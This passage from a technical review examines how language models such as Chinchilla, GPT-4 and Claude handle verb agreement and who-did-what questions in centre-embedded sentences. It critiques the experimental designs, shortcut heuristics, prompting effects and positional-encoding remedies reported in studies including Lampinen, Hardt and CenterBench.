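Without examples, Chinchilla seems to have had a general preference for the plural, which each plural noun strengthened. It was not simply matching the nearest noun, because it would then have failed on every SPS and PPS sentence, and it did not always choose the plural, because it would then have failed on every SSS sentence. When the inner subject was singular, making the third noun plural added about 50 percentage points to the error rate, and making the outer subject plural added between 15 and 20. The nearby third noun therefore had roughly three times the effect of the outer subject, whereas the outer subject was the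 main source of error in the Italian LSTM, so the two networks can both be below chance on PSP for different reasons.

Chinchilla got 68 per cent of the inner verbs right on average across the eight versions. Its accuracy was 100 per cent on one version and 8 per cent on another, so the average alone gives a misleading impression of mediocre performance.

Both of Chinchilla's tendencies also appear early in the training of much smaller models. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested transformers of 14 to 410 million weights throughout training, using simpler sentences such as *The athletes near the bike know*. At first the models favoured the more frequent verb form, whatever the subject. They then matched the verb to the noun just before it, so accuracy rose on some versions of the sentences and fell on others, while average accuracy barely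 changed. After that, accuracy improved on all versions. Below-chance accuracy can therefore be a stage in learning agreement, at least in sentences without relative clauses.

### Putting example sentences before the test

Lampinen objects that the people and the models took different tests. The people knew they were in an experiment and should look for mistakes. They did 40 practice trials at the start of each session and got feedback after every trial on whether they were right. The models got only the beginning of a sentence, which Lampinen compares to shouting the question at a stranger in the street. A model trained on web text has learned to predict what people write, including their mistakes, and nothing in the test indicated that it should use correct grammar.

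He therefore placed two or eight correct sentences before each test sentence. One of the shorter prompts consisted of *The computer that the children build is fancy* and a similar sentence about some chairs and a professor. Both have the easy structure, in which the inner verb directly follows its subject. The eight-sentence prompts also included simple sentences like *The dogs eat meat*, and only one or two sentences with a phrase between the inner subject and its verb. None of the prompt sentences had the PSP structure or shared nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test. Chinchilla received no instructions or feedback.

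Giving the larger model two examples reduced its PSP errors from 91.8 to 19.2 per cent, and giving it eight reduced them to 15.8 per cent. With two examples, it did better than the Italian participants in every version. A smaller model with 7 billion weights also did better than the participants, with PSP errors of 24.6 and 21.6 per cent.

The prompts might have helped by supplying the nested structure being tested. To check this, Lampinen replaced the nested examples with sentences in which each verb comes before the next subject, such as *The scientist researches what the teachers see*. Chinchilla then made somewhat more errors on PSP sentences, but still far fewer than people. The examples seem to have worked mainly by signalling that correct sentences with several nouns and verbs would follow. Errors on SPS sentences, which need a plural verb, fell from 14.9 to 3.6 per cent. They would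 have risen if the examples had only made singular verbs more likely.

The prompts did not change Chinchilla's weights, and two sentences about computers and chairs can hardly teach English agreement, so the model must already have learned most of what it needed. Its score without examples was therefore not evidence that it lacked the rule. This may not be true of the GPT-2 models. Lampinen didn't test them with prompts, and he notes that larger models tend to benefit more from prompts.

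However, the results depend a good deal on the prompt. Instructions for a "language comprehension study" made little difference. Presenting the test sentences as examples from Noam Chomsky reduced errors but left accuracy on PSP sentences below chance. When Lampinen shuffled his examples at random, one resulting prompt contained mostly sentences with a singular outer subject and a plural inner one, and errors rose noticeably on sentences with the opposite pattern.

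Without examples in the prompt, Chinchilla got the outer verb wrong in 76.4 per cent of SPP sentences. Eight examples reduced this to 8.8 per cent, but the same prompts raised the error rate in PSP sentences from 3.7 to 21.3 per cent. Testing with one prompt and scoring one verb could therefore greatly overstate or understate a model's ability.

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) takes Lampinen's results as support for the view that models surpass people because they retain more of the preceding text. This could explain why Chinchilla does better than people once it has examples, but it can't explain why the model fails without them, since it had access to every word of the sentence in both cases.

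The results also bear on whether the distinction between competence and performance applies to models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that it doesn't, because there is no reason to think that more time or working memory would change a model's answers on centre embedding or agreement. Lampinen didn't vary time or working memory, so his results don't refute this. But he did find that a model's answers can be a poor guide to what it can do, and the same problem in people is the main reason for drawing the distinction.

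### Extra attractors and an extra clause

With eight examples in place, Lampinen made the PSP sentences harder in two ways. Adding two more plural phrases just before the inner verb, such as *by the benches near the ponds*, raised errors from 15.8 to 19.5 per cent. Adding another clause around the sentence raised them to 38.7 per cent. An example of the deeper structure is:

- The writers whom the actors that the boy near the girls interrupts know are tired.

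This has embedding depth 2. Lampinen points out that if Chinchilla had relied mainly on nearby nouns, the extra phrases should have hurt its performance more than a noun at the start of the sentence did. The model therefore seems to depend less on the nearest noun when given examples than without them.

An error rate of 38.7 per cent is still lower than people's rate on the easier PSP sentences, but it isn't strong evidence that Chinchilla can handle depth 2. Lampinen's table gives error rates at this depth only for the innermost verb, *interrupts*. The verb *know* would have been a better test, because the LSTMs trained on an invented language also did well on innermost verbs in deep sentences but failed on the middle ones.

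### Searching the training data

Chinchilla might have done well because its training data included the test sentences. Lampinen thinks this unlikely, since that data dates from 2020 and the test sentences came out later. He also searched the web pages in the training data for any sentence that combined the test's nouns, verbs and prepositions in the same pattern, and found none.

He then allowed any nouns and verbs in the pattern *The … that the … near the …* followed by two more words, with *behind*, *before* or *beside* also accepted in place of *near*. This produced 181 matches. All of the 50 he read had a singular first noun. Forty began with *The fact that the*, and six more began with similar phrases such as *The probability that the*. Of the 50, 43 were really nested, and at least seven of those contained clear grammatical mistakes.

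The search supports Lampinen's case more strongly than he says. In *the fact that the man near the door listened*, the clause states what the fact is, and *fact* is not the object of *listened*. Most of the matches were probably of this kind, so the sample may have contained no object relative clauses like those in the test. The mistakes also give some support to his idea that models imitate careless writing. But if about one nested sentence in six contains a mistake, a model that predicted such text accurately would still usually prefer the correct verb, so imitation alone is unlikely to account for an error rate of 92 per cent.

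A search for the deeper structure found no matches, but this does not establish that depth 2 was new to Chinchilla. The search pattern didn't allow *who*. It also required a prepositional phrase inside the innermost clause, so it would have missed *The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed*. The broader search was also restrictive, since it left out *of*, *in*, adjectives, and every noun preceded by *a*. The test therefore shows that Chinchilla could apply agreement to new sentences with a rare structure, but it is still unknown whether the model generalised to a new depth.

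### How people do at first

People improve with practice, so Lampinen reanalysed the Italian data, which Lakretz had shared, to see how participants did before they had much practice. He looked at the first time each participant saw a wrong inner verb in each version after the initial training. Participants missed 53.7 per cent of the wrong verbs in PSP sentences and 61.8 per cent in PSS sentences, and neither rate is clearly different from chance.

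Only 55 people completed the experiment, so the margin of error on the PSP figure is about ±13 percentage points. Each person saw that kind of mistake just five times. Their errors seemed to decline with repetition, but the trend was not quite significant (p = 0.063). The data undermine the claim that people, unlike transformers, handle these sentences reliably without help, though they don't establish that people start at chance.

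People's errors also varied across the versions differently from Chinchilla's. When all three nouns were singular, people's error rate was 14.5 per cent. It rose to 61.8 per cent when only the outer subject was plural, but to just 32.7 per cent when only the third noun was plural. People seem to have had more trouble with the outer subject, while Chinchilla, when given no examples, seems to have had more trouble with the nearest noun. With so few participants this is only suggestive, but it is a reason to compare all eight versions and not just the hardest.

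### What would make the comparison fair

Lampinen's prompts remove the largest difference between the two tests, but several others remain. One is that the participants read Italian, while Chinchilla was tested in English. In English the singular verb has the extra ending and the plural is the bare form, whereas Lakretz and colleagues regard the plural as the marked form in Italian. One of the three things that make PSP hard in English may therefore not have affected the participants.

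The tasks differed too. People could notice a mistake at any point up to the end of the sentence, while the model had to choose between two forms at the verb. People also had to reject a sentence, and someone inclined to accept odd sentences will miss most of the wrong verbs even if they know the rule. This bias has no effect in a forced choice, because the model has to pick one of the two forms. Chance is therefore a much clearer standard for the model than for people.

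In a closer comparison, English speakers would get the same examples as the model, see the same sentence beginnings and choose between the same two verbs. Researchers would report the speakers' first answers separately from later ones. For the model, Lampinen recommends trying several prompts with a balance of singular and plural nouns. He also warns against assuming that people would get everything right. Chinchilla's 38.7 per cent error rate looks less like a failure when compared with how people did on an easier sentence.

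Even then, equal scores would not mean that models and people process the sentences in the same way. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) compares predictions from eleven transformers, the largest being Google's Gemma-3 with 4 billion weights, to the reading times of 60 people. It uses short relative clauses such as *The marines who the officer wants to promote*. When *want* incorrectly replaces *wants*, people read it faster if the outer noun is *marines* than if it is *marine*. The outer noun has no reliable effect in the other three combinations of subject number and correctness.

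None of the eleven models matched this pattern, and their results differed from one another. Ten of them gave the correct *want* after *officers* a higher probability when the outer noun was singular, which no theory of agreement errors predicts. The models still generally gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. Correct forms were on average 5.3 bits less surprising, or about 40 times as probable. This is consistent with the English transformers' nearly perfect scores on short inner dependencies in 2022.

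Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the longer test on the leading models of 2025 and 2026, so the best results still come from Chinchilla, a 2022 model. Anyone who repeats it will need new sentences, because the originals have been public for years and could now be in the training data. Studies of newer models have tended to test comprehension instead of verb agreement, as *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) does with sentences of up to depth 6.

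## Asking large language models who did what

Anyone who can chat with a language model can ask it who did what in a nested sentence and check the answer. This doesn't require the model's probabilities, which companies often don't release, and people can answer the same questions. These questions also demand more than tests of verb agreement do, because *The dog chases the cat* and *The cat chases the dog* have the same verb form but reverse who chases whom.

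### When outsiders can't see the training data

El-Naggar and colleagues chose their models' training sentences, and Lampinen could at least search Chinchilla's training data. But companies don't disclose what models such as GPT-4 were trained on, so an outside tester can't check directly whether a test is out-of-distribution.

A sentence in the pattern of *The cat that the dog chased meowed* has only 27 words at depth 6, and large language models train on documents of many thousands of words. Such sentences therefore don't test length generalisation, and untrained positions can't explain a model's errors on them.

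Hardt assumes that multiple centre embedding is extremely rare in GPT-4's training data, which fits Karlsson's corpus counts. But even if only one sentence in a hundred million had depth 3, a training set of a hundred billion sentences would contain a thousand of them. Linguists also publish deeply nested sentences in textbooks and papers, often with an explanation of who did what. A model that handles depth 4 may have generalised from shallower sentences or learned from deep ones, and an outsider can't tell which.

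A tester can still measure how quickly accuracy falls with depth, and check whether the answers depend on clause structure or on an easier clue, such as word position or meaning.

### Hardt's test of four models

In late 2024, Hardt tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3 on sentences of depths 1 to 4. A program filled a fixed pattern with random choices from seven nouns, such as *teacher* and *driver*, and five verbs, such as *saw* and *hit*. Any of these people could see or hit any other, so meaning gives no help. The sentences leave out *that*:

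- The teacher the student the driver the girl saw hit likes is happy.

This sentence has depth 3. In it, the girl saw the driver, the driver hit the student, and the student likes the teacher. The first question was always about the innermost verb, here *Who saw who?*, and the model had to answer in the form *the girl saw the driver*. Some prompts also contained worked examples, each with a sentence, a question and the right answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 200 questions.

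| Model | Worked examples | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | none | 100.0 | 50.0 | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4 | five | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 84.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 54.5 | 35.5 | 11.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | five | 100.0 | 88.5 | 58.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | none | 84.5 | 64.0 | 53.5 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | five | 76.0 | 46.5 | 21.0 | 9.5 |

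Without worked examples, the larger Llama model beat GPT-4 at every depth beyond the first. Adding five examples reversed the ranking, because GPT-4 improved greatly and Llama got worse. The smaller Llama model, which the table omits, scored at most 1.5 per cent in any setting. At depth 1 there are only two nouns, so a model that put them in random order would be right half the time. A score near zero therefore suggests that the small model had trouble with the required form of answer or consistently reversed the nouns, and doesn't show how well it understood the sentences.

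In an informal survey, nine people answered similar questions and got 89 per cent right at depth 1, 61 per cent at depth 2 and 53 per cent at depth 3. They did better at depths 2 and 3 than GPT-4 did without examples, but much worse than GPT-4 did with five examples.

The examples always had the same depth as the test sentence, so GPT-4 could have copied the answer pattern from them. Chinchilla couldn't do this in Lampinen's test because his examples had an easier structure than his test sentences. One could test depth generalisation within the prompt by giving examples of depths 1 and 2 and then asking about depths 3 and 4.

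### A search to the left

A model could copy a simple pattern. It would find the question's verb in the sentence, then take the nearest noun to the left as the subject and the next noun to the left as the object. In the sentence about the teacher, this works for the innermost verb but fails for the one after it.

| Question | Nearest two nouns to the left | Answer from the shortcut | Correct answer |
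|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw who? | girl, driver | the girl saw the driver | the girl saw the driver |
| Who hit who? | girl, driver | the girl hit the driver | the driver hit the student |

The shortcut gives the right answer to the first question at every depth, so GPT-4's score of 84.5 per cent at depth 4 is weak evidence that it tracked four nested clauses. Hardt saw this problem and ran a second test with questions about the second-innermost verb (*Who hit who?*).

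A model could also take a shortcut on that question by counting words. Every noun phrase in the first two tests has two words, so the subject of *hit* is always four words to its left and the object six, whatever the depth. For a third test, Hardt added an adjective to some of the nouns, as in *the young student*, which makes these distances vary. The next table shows GPT-4's accuracy on the harder question in both versions.

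| Worked examples | Two-word phrases: depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Mixed lengths: depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Five | 90.5 | 98.0 | 41.0 | 99.5 | 74.0 | 26.0 |
| Ten | 95.0 | 98.0 | 33.5 | 91.5 | 83.0 | 15.0 |
| Twenty | 100.0 | 100.0 | 43.5 | 87.0 | 99.0 | 60.0 |

Without examples, GPT-4 did worse at depths 3 and 4 than picking two different nouns at random, which would be right one time in twelve at depth 3 and one in twenty at depth 4. Hardt looked at the first ten errors in several settings. At depths 2 and 3, most of these errors on the harder question had both nouns wrong. The leftward search produces this kind of error, but so do other mistakes.

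With examples, GPT-4 was nearly perfect at depth 3 even when the noun phrases varied in length, so it wasn't just counting words, but it could have been counting nouns. Taking the second and third nouns to the left gives the right answer at every depth and for phrases of any length, and the model could learn this from a prompt in which every example asks about the same verb. Mixing questions about different verbs in one prompt would rule this out, as would including a phrase like *near the boy*, which adds a noun without adding a clause.

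The scores at depth 4 also vary widely. For two-word phrases, accuracy was 43.5 per cent with twenty examples, 84.0 with twenty-five and 69.0 with thirty. Chance variation in 200 questions is about seven points either way, so the number or choice of examples must have mattered a great deal. Hardt's summary of what GPT-4 can do relies partly on the 84.0 per cent score, the highest from six settings.

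In a fourth test, GPT-4 judged whether sentences were grammatical, and half of them were missing a verb. Readers of English often don't notice such an omission. GPT-4 scored at or below chance (50 per cent) with no examples and close to chance with five. With ten, it scored 83.5 per cent at depth 2, 66.5 at depth 3 and 59.0 at depth 4. It could have scored perfectly by counting nouns and verbs, so it evidently wasn't doing this reliably.

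Hardt tentatively concludes that GPT-4 may have acquired the ideal grammar and have milder performance limits than people. On this view, the examples clarify the task rather than teach GPT-4 about nesting. He acknowledges that GPT-4 may instead simply be good at learning from examples. The results can't distinguish between these explanations because the examples demonstrated both the task and the structure.

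### Examples without double nesting

A later experiment avoided this problem. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence, including centre embedding at depth 2, as in *The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat*. The worked examples included relative clauses at depth 1 but no double embedding.

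GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 90 per cent correctly. The human participants scored 32.3 per cent, but under much harder conditions. They saw the words one at a time, half a second apart, and had five seconds to answer. Failing to answer counted as an error.

The study also has a right-branching control that describes the same events, such as *The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat*. GPT-5 scored 95 per cent on these sentences and GPT-4.1 scored 88, both slightly below their scores on the nested ones, so double nesting did not measurably reduce their accuracy. The smallest Llama model fell from 83 per cent on the control to 33 on the nested sentences.

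But every question was about the innermost clause (*Who did the student like?*), so the leftward search always gives the right answer. The strongest models' scores therefore don't show whether those models could have identified who called whom.

### Plausible and implausible sentences in CenterBench

A model could also answer *Who chased the cat?* just from knowing that dogs often chase cats. Sangmitra Madhusudan, Kaige Chen and Ali Emami designed CenterBench to measure how much models depend on such knowledge, and reported the results in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* in October 2025.

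CenterBench has 360 sentences, 30 plausible and 30 implausible ones at each depth from 1 to 6. It has six questions about every noun, 9,720 in total. Because the questions cover every noun, the leftward search also fails, since no fixed position gives the right answer each time.

GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences, such as *The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over*. For the implausible ones, a program picked nouns with typical verbs and gave each noun the verb of the next, with the last noun getting the verb of the first. One result is *The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied*, in which the train pedals, the airplane whistles and the bicycle taxis. A model that relied only on which verb usually goes with which noun would get these relations wrong.

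The questions come in three groups. For *The dog that the mailman startled barked*, they include:

- Easy: *What did the dog do?* and *Who startled the dog?*
- Medium: *How many distinct entities are in the sentence?* and *What did the entity that was startled do?*
- Hard: *What series of events led to the dog's action?* and *What is the consequence of the dog's involvement?*

Madhusudan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows the scores they reported, averaged over the three models. The models answered without writing out any reasoning first.

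| Depth | All questions, plausible | All questions, implausible | Easy questions, plausible | Easy questions, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 99% | 96% |
| 2 | 66% | 59% | 84% | 70% |
| 3 | 54% | 44% | 78% | 57% |
| 4 | 50% | 38% | 72% | 41% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% | 67% | 37% |
| 6 | 43% | 31% | 60% | 32% |

Accuracy fell steadily as depth increased. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences was negligible at depth 1 and grew to 11 points across all questions. On the easy questions, which come closest to asking who did what, it reached 28 points.

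The paper's best-known figure is a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude, which Madhusudan and colleagues describe as the median over every combination of depth and question type. That figure is hard to reconcile with Claude's scores in the same paper, where the gap averages about 8 points. Most of the effect comes from the easy questions, where Claude's gap at depth 6 was 38 points.

### The effect of written reasoning

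Each of the three models has a counterpart that writes out its reasoning before it answers. For Claude and Gemini this is an optional mode, while DeepSeek-V3's counterpart is a separate model, DeepSeek-R1. The next table shows accuracy on the easy questions at depth 6.

| Model | Plausible, no reasoning | Plausible, reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Implausible, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
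| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.9% | 94.6% | 43.0% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek | 45.6% | 89.5% | 20.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.6% | 79.1% | 32.7% | 69.0% |

With reasoning, Claude correctly answered 92 per cent of the questions about implausible sentences with six nested clauses, and its plausibility gap shrank from 38 points to under 3. It could hardly have done this without pairing most of the nouns and verbs correctly, so its low score without reasoning is poor evidence that it lacked the rule.

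Written reasoning probably helps the way pencil and paper help with multiplication. The model can write down that the truck hit the car, then attend to that text when it works out the next clause. For comprehension questions, these gains count against the claim in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* that more time and memory would make no difference. Still, a model that reasons in writing may be applying a textbook procedure, such as listing the nouns and then reading the verbs off in reverse. That would show that the model can follow the rule, but not that it uses the rule when it processes ordinary text.

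Reasoning doesn't always help. In Amouyal and colleagues' experiment, turning it on raised accuracy on double centre embedding by 35 points for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, but lowered it by 27 points for one with 0.6 billion. GPT-5 and o3 each did as well at low reasoning effort as at high, but they had little room to improve.

### Do the models abandon syntax?

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models shift from analysing structure to relying on semantic associations as sentences become more complex. They reason that a model that analysed structure should do equally well on both versions, because the two have the same structure.

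That inference is too strong. Suppose a model has tracked the clauses, but its analysis leaves unclear whether the car or the truck did the bumping. It would be sensible to use world knowledge to decide, and to rely on it more as nesting makes the structure less certain. The gap would then widen with depth even though the model never stopped using syntax. Claude's 43 per cent on the easy questions at depth 6 supports this reading. With seven nouns, guessing would be right about one time in six at best, and relying on typical pairings of noun and verb would give wrong answers.

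Some errors show meaning overriding structure. In one depth-6 sentence about seven vehicles, the bicycle orbits the ambulance and the ambulance cycles around the train. Asked what the bicycle did, Gemini answered "cycled around", even with reasoning turned on. In another case, it declined to name who read the mailman his rights, although the sentence made clear that the teacher did. Counting how often wrong answers give the noun's typical action would test the claim about associations more directly than the gap does.

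The plausible and implausible sentences match in structure but also differ in vocabulary, because the program built the implausible ones from a separate list of nouns and verbs. Many of these verbs are long or unusual, such as *lane-split past* and *blared the siren at*, and in a row of seven it can be hard to see where one ends and the next begins. This may explain some of the gap. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that familiar word pairings are part of what makes a sentence plausible, so they broke them intentionally. This answers the objection about pairings but doesn't address the length and rarity of the words.

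A tester could remove these differences by rearranging the nouns of a single sentence, as in *The cat that the dog chased meowed* and *The dog that the cat chased meowed*. Adding a neutral version about people who could all do the same things to each other, as in Hardt's sentences, would show how much of the gap comes from plausible sentences being easier and how much from implausible ones being harder.

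### Low scores with other causes

We can't learn much about nesting from the hard questions, because the models did badly on them even at depth 1, scoring between 41 and 65 per cent. The same models got at least 95 per cent of the easy questions right at that depth, so they had understood the sentences. For *The dog that the mailman startled barked*, the answer key gives "none" as the consequence of the dog's involvement, so someone who answered that the dog barked would be marked wrong. The models may have scored low mostly because they failed to guess what such questions mean.

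Madhusudan and colleagues also report that plausibility lowers models' accuracy on questions about consequences, from 20.4 per cent on implausible sentences to 14.8 per cent on plausible ones. Both scores are so low that it is risky to read much into the difference.

Reasoning lowered some scores. On the medium questions about implausible sentences, Claude fell from 95.0 to 82.5 per cent at depth 1, and Gemini fell from 100 to 80. Half of the medium questions ask for the number of entities, and the answer key for these is open to dispute, so the lower scores do not show that reasoning made the models worse at understanding a single relative clause. For *The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case*, the answer in the key is three. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 all answered four after some reasoning, because they counted the case as an entity.

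Four is a reasonable answer, though Madhusudan and colleagues treat it as overthinking. The same dispute arises whenever a verb phrase contains a noun, as in *delivered mail to* and *took food orders from*. Such phrases are common in the implausible sentences about people, which may explain some of the drop.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2,658 tokens (words or pieces of words) about the lawyer before settling on four. But *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model often writes about 1,000 tokens, and sometimes around 3,000, even for control sentences without complex syntax, so the amount it writes is a poor measure of how difficult the nesting is for it.

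The instructions to use the exact words of the sentence and give no explanation may also have lowered the models' scores. People checked the automatic scoring of the plausible answers and corrected the mistakes, about 1 per cent of the total. They did not check the scoring of the implausible answers, which puts those at a slight disadvantage, but one far too small to explain the gap.

### Twenty-four people and eight sentences

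The comparison with people is the weakest part of CenterBench. Twenty-four volunteers each read one sentence and answered six questions about one of its nouns. Each version had one sentence at each depth from 1 to 4, and three volunteers read each sentence, so every human score is based on 18 answers.

On plausible sentences, people scored 83 per cent at depth 1, 67 at depth 2, 39 at depth 3 and 72 at depth 4. Madhusudan and colleagues contrast this uneven pattern with the models' steady decline and suggest that people may process the sentences differently. But a fourth nested clause is unlikely to make a sentence easier. Scores probably rose at depth 4 because the sentence or the noun asked about was easier than at depth 3, or because the three readers were better. If people had been tested on 30 sentences at each depth, as the models were, their scores might well have declined steadily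 too.

### Newer models

CenterBench appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026 and the study by Amouyal and colleagues in July 2026, but neither covers a model newer than GPT-5. Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments. Nobody appears to have published a comprehension test of centre embedding on the leading models of 2026, so we don't know how well current models do or at what depth they begin to fail.

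The closest test is *HypotaxBench* (2026), which asked 27 models in April 2026 to write the most deeply nested sentence they could. An automatic parser measured the nesting, and one Qwen model reached 24 levels of clauses within clauses. The benchmark tests writing, not comprehension. The nesting can also be right-branching, so the result provides little evidence about centre embedding.

As with the agreement test, a newer model would need new sentences, because Madhusudan and colleagues have made the originals public.

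## Finding the cause of a failure and correcting it

Suppose a transformer has trained only on sentences of up to eight words, including *The cat that the dog chased meowed*, and then gets this thirteen-word sentence wrong:

- The cat that the dog that the tired little boy saw chased meowed.

A failure has at least four possible causes, and only the last means that the model has learned the wrong rule. A tester should check them in the order the table lists them, because either of the first two can make the model fail on any long sentence and hide the others.

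| Suspected cause | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Positions never trained | Every sentence over eight words goes wrong, even a shallow one | Number the words of a familiar sentence from 6 to 13 instead of 1 to 8 |
| A habit of stopping at familiar lengths | The model expects the sentence to end around word eight | Forbid the end mark and compare the other words |
| Interference among stored nouns | Long shallow sentences are fine, but verbs in nested ones agree with the wrong noun | Replace the intervening nouns with adverbs |
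| Training data that fit a simpler rule | Familiar structures are perfect, and new ones go wrong in a consistent way | Use sentences on which the two rules disagree |

### Positions that training never reached

In the example, *cat* is word 2 and *meowed* is word 13, so they are eleven words apart. *Dog* and *chased* are seven apart, the greatest distance possible in an eight-word sentence. The model's positional encoding determines what is new to it.

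Absolute encoding gives each position its own list of numbers. If the model learns these lists, training adjusts the first eight and leaves the rest at their random starting values. The last five words, *little boy saw chased meowed*, therefore come with lists the model has never learned to use. The sine and cosine version computes the lists from a formula, so they aren't random, but the last five are still unfamiliar to the model.

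Relative encoding marks how far apart two words are. The distance between *dog* and *chased* is just within the trained range, but the distance between *cat* and *meowed* exceeds it. Of the 78 pairs of words in the sentence, 15 are farther apart than any pair in training.

Randomised encoding numbers the words of an eight-word training sentence with increasing values from a wider range, such as 3, 7, 8, 15, 19, 22, 30 and 34. This preserves word order, and over many sentences the model trains on every number in the range and on large gaps between numbers. A simpler variant shifts the whole sentence by a random offset, so its words might be numbered 6 to 13. The model then trains on every position but on no distance greater than seven.

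A model without position encoding gets no explicit signal of word order, but it can still work out the order to some extent because each word attends only to itself and earlier words. If the model spreads its attention evenly, a start mark receives 1/9 of that attention at word 8 and 1/14 at word 13. The value at word 13 is also new, but it continues a smooth trend.

The control in the table works for absolute encodings because renumbering a familiar sentence changes only the positions. Renumbering has no effect with a relative encoding, so the tester instead needs a shallow sentence with a long gap between subject and verb.

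Changing the positional encoding can correct a failure. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, published in October 2026, tried nine encodings and three model sizes, with five runs of each combination. The models trained on inputs of size 8 to 32, and a run counted as successful if it scored at least 90 per cent at every size up to 256. On brackets of one type with unlimited nesting, one of the 135 runs succeeded. That run used no positional encoding, and each string began with a start mark. In a separate experiment, models with rotary encoding, a common relative type, failed on the same task above size 64 even when they had trained on strings of that size, so longer training strings would not have been enough.

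But no encoding was best for every task. Encodings built from sine and cosine waves worked for looking up a numbered item in a list, and relative encodings worked for finding what had followed an earlier occurrence of a symbol. A tester who tries only one encoding may be measuring how well that encoding suits the task. The other remedy is to change the training data, as Wu and colleagues did by joining sentences end to end.

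### A habit of stopping at familiar lengths

Language models usually predict an end mark as well as words, and a model trained on sentences of up to eight words learns to predict it after the eighth word at the latest. This causes errors only when the test sentences are longer, as in Kim and Linzen's recursion tests, where most of the wrong formulas ended too early.

To check whether a model fails because it stops too early, the tester can set the probability of the end mark to zero and see whether the model continues correctly. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) uses a more lenient control called a length oracle, which lets the model write past the correct length and then cuts the output at the best place.

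To correct the failure, they also tried leaving the end mark out of training. They trained LSTMs on strings with two bracket types and a limit on nesting, then tested them on strings about ten times as long with the same limit. A prediction counted as correct if the right closing bracket received more than 80 per cent of the probability given to all closing brackets. The table gives the median of five runs.

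| Most brackets open at once | Training length | Test length | With end mark | Without end mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 60% | 86% |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 68% | 98% |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 68% | 96% |

All the networks were perfect at the training lengths. The end mark plays no part in this score, so stopping early can't explain the difference. Training with an end mark must have affected how the networks kept track of the brackets.

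Newman and colleagues found a likely reason in the hidden states, which clustered by which brackets were open. In networks trained with an end mark, the states also drifted from one side of each cluster to the other as the string went on. Beyond the training length, they moved past the edge of the clusters, and the networks began to make errors in tracking open brackets. The drift was much weaker in networks trained without an end mark.

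Forbidding the end mark at test time can therefore reveal that a network has learned to stop too early, but it doesn't undo the damage to the hidden states. Newman and colleagues saw the same thing on SCAN, a dataset in which a network translates commands such as *walk left twice* into a sequence of actions. Even with the length oracle, networks trained with an end mark did up to 40 per cent worse than those trained without one. Leaving out the end mark during training helped less consistently in German-to-English translation.

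A network trained this way cannot end a sentence, but a simple classifier could still predict from its hidden states, with 92 to 100 per cent accuracy, whether a long string was allowed to end at a given point.

Repeating El-Naggar's experiment without an end mark could show how much of the LSTM's poor perplexity on long sentences came from learning the eight-word limit.

### Interference among stored nouns

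If a model handles long shallow sentences but not nested ones of the same length, it may be confusing the nouns in the sentence. In that case, its wrong verbs tend to agree with a noun other than the subject. Accuracy falls, sometimes below chance, when the other nouns differ in number from the subject, and recovers when they match it.

The first step is to rule out the distance between subject and verb as the cause. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) includes sentences that are useful for this. Two other nouns separate the subject from its verb in *The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves*, while only adverbs do in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*. With enough adverbs to make the distances equal, a model that fails only on the first kind of sentence has trouble with the nouns, not the distance.

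Extra memory sometimes helps. The stack-like record in Murty's transformer raised accuracy on new bracket depths by about 28 points. But Lakretz's networks with stacks still did not handle new depths reliably, so a network also has to learn to use its memory.

Example sentences in the prompt and written reasoning can also help large models. These methods reveal more about the cause of a failure than retraining does because they leave the weights unchanged. If a model succeeds only after retraining, the tester knows that the network can learn the rule, but not whether it had the rule before.

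### Training data that fit a simpler rule

Qin and colleagues studied a case where the training data couldn't settle which rule was right. Their transformers turned statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb such as *does* to the front:

- *My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait* becomes *Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?*

A model could move the auxiliary of the main clause, which is the English rule, or just the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules give the right answer here, and the same was true of every question in training. They disagree on *My unicorn who doesn't sing does move*. The English rule gives *Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?*, and the other gives *Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?*

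A model that forms questions by always moving the first auxiliary gets them wrong whenever the subject contains a relative clause with its own auxiliary, because it has successfully learned a rule that differs from the English one.

The correction came from a second task, in which the models only had to repeat a statement. Repeating a sentence doesn't reveal how to turn it into a question, so Qin and colleagues could include centre-embedded statements without giving away the answer. They compared three training sets, with 50 random seeds each:

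- With questions only, no model learned the English rule.
- With right-branching statements added, still none did.
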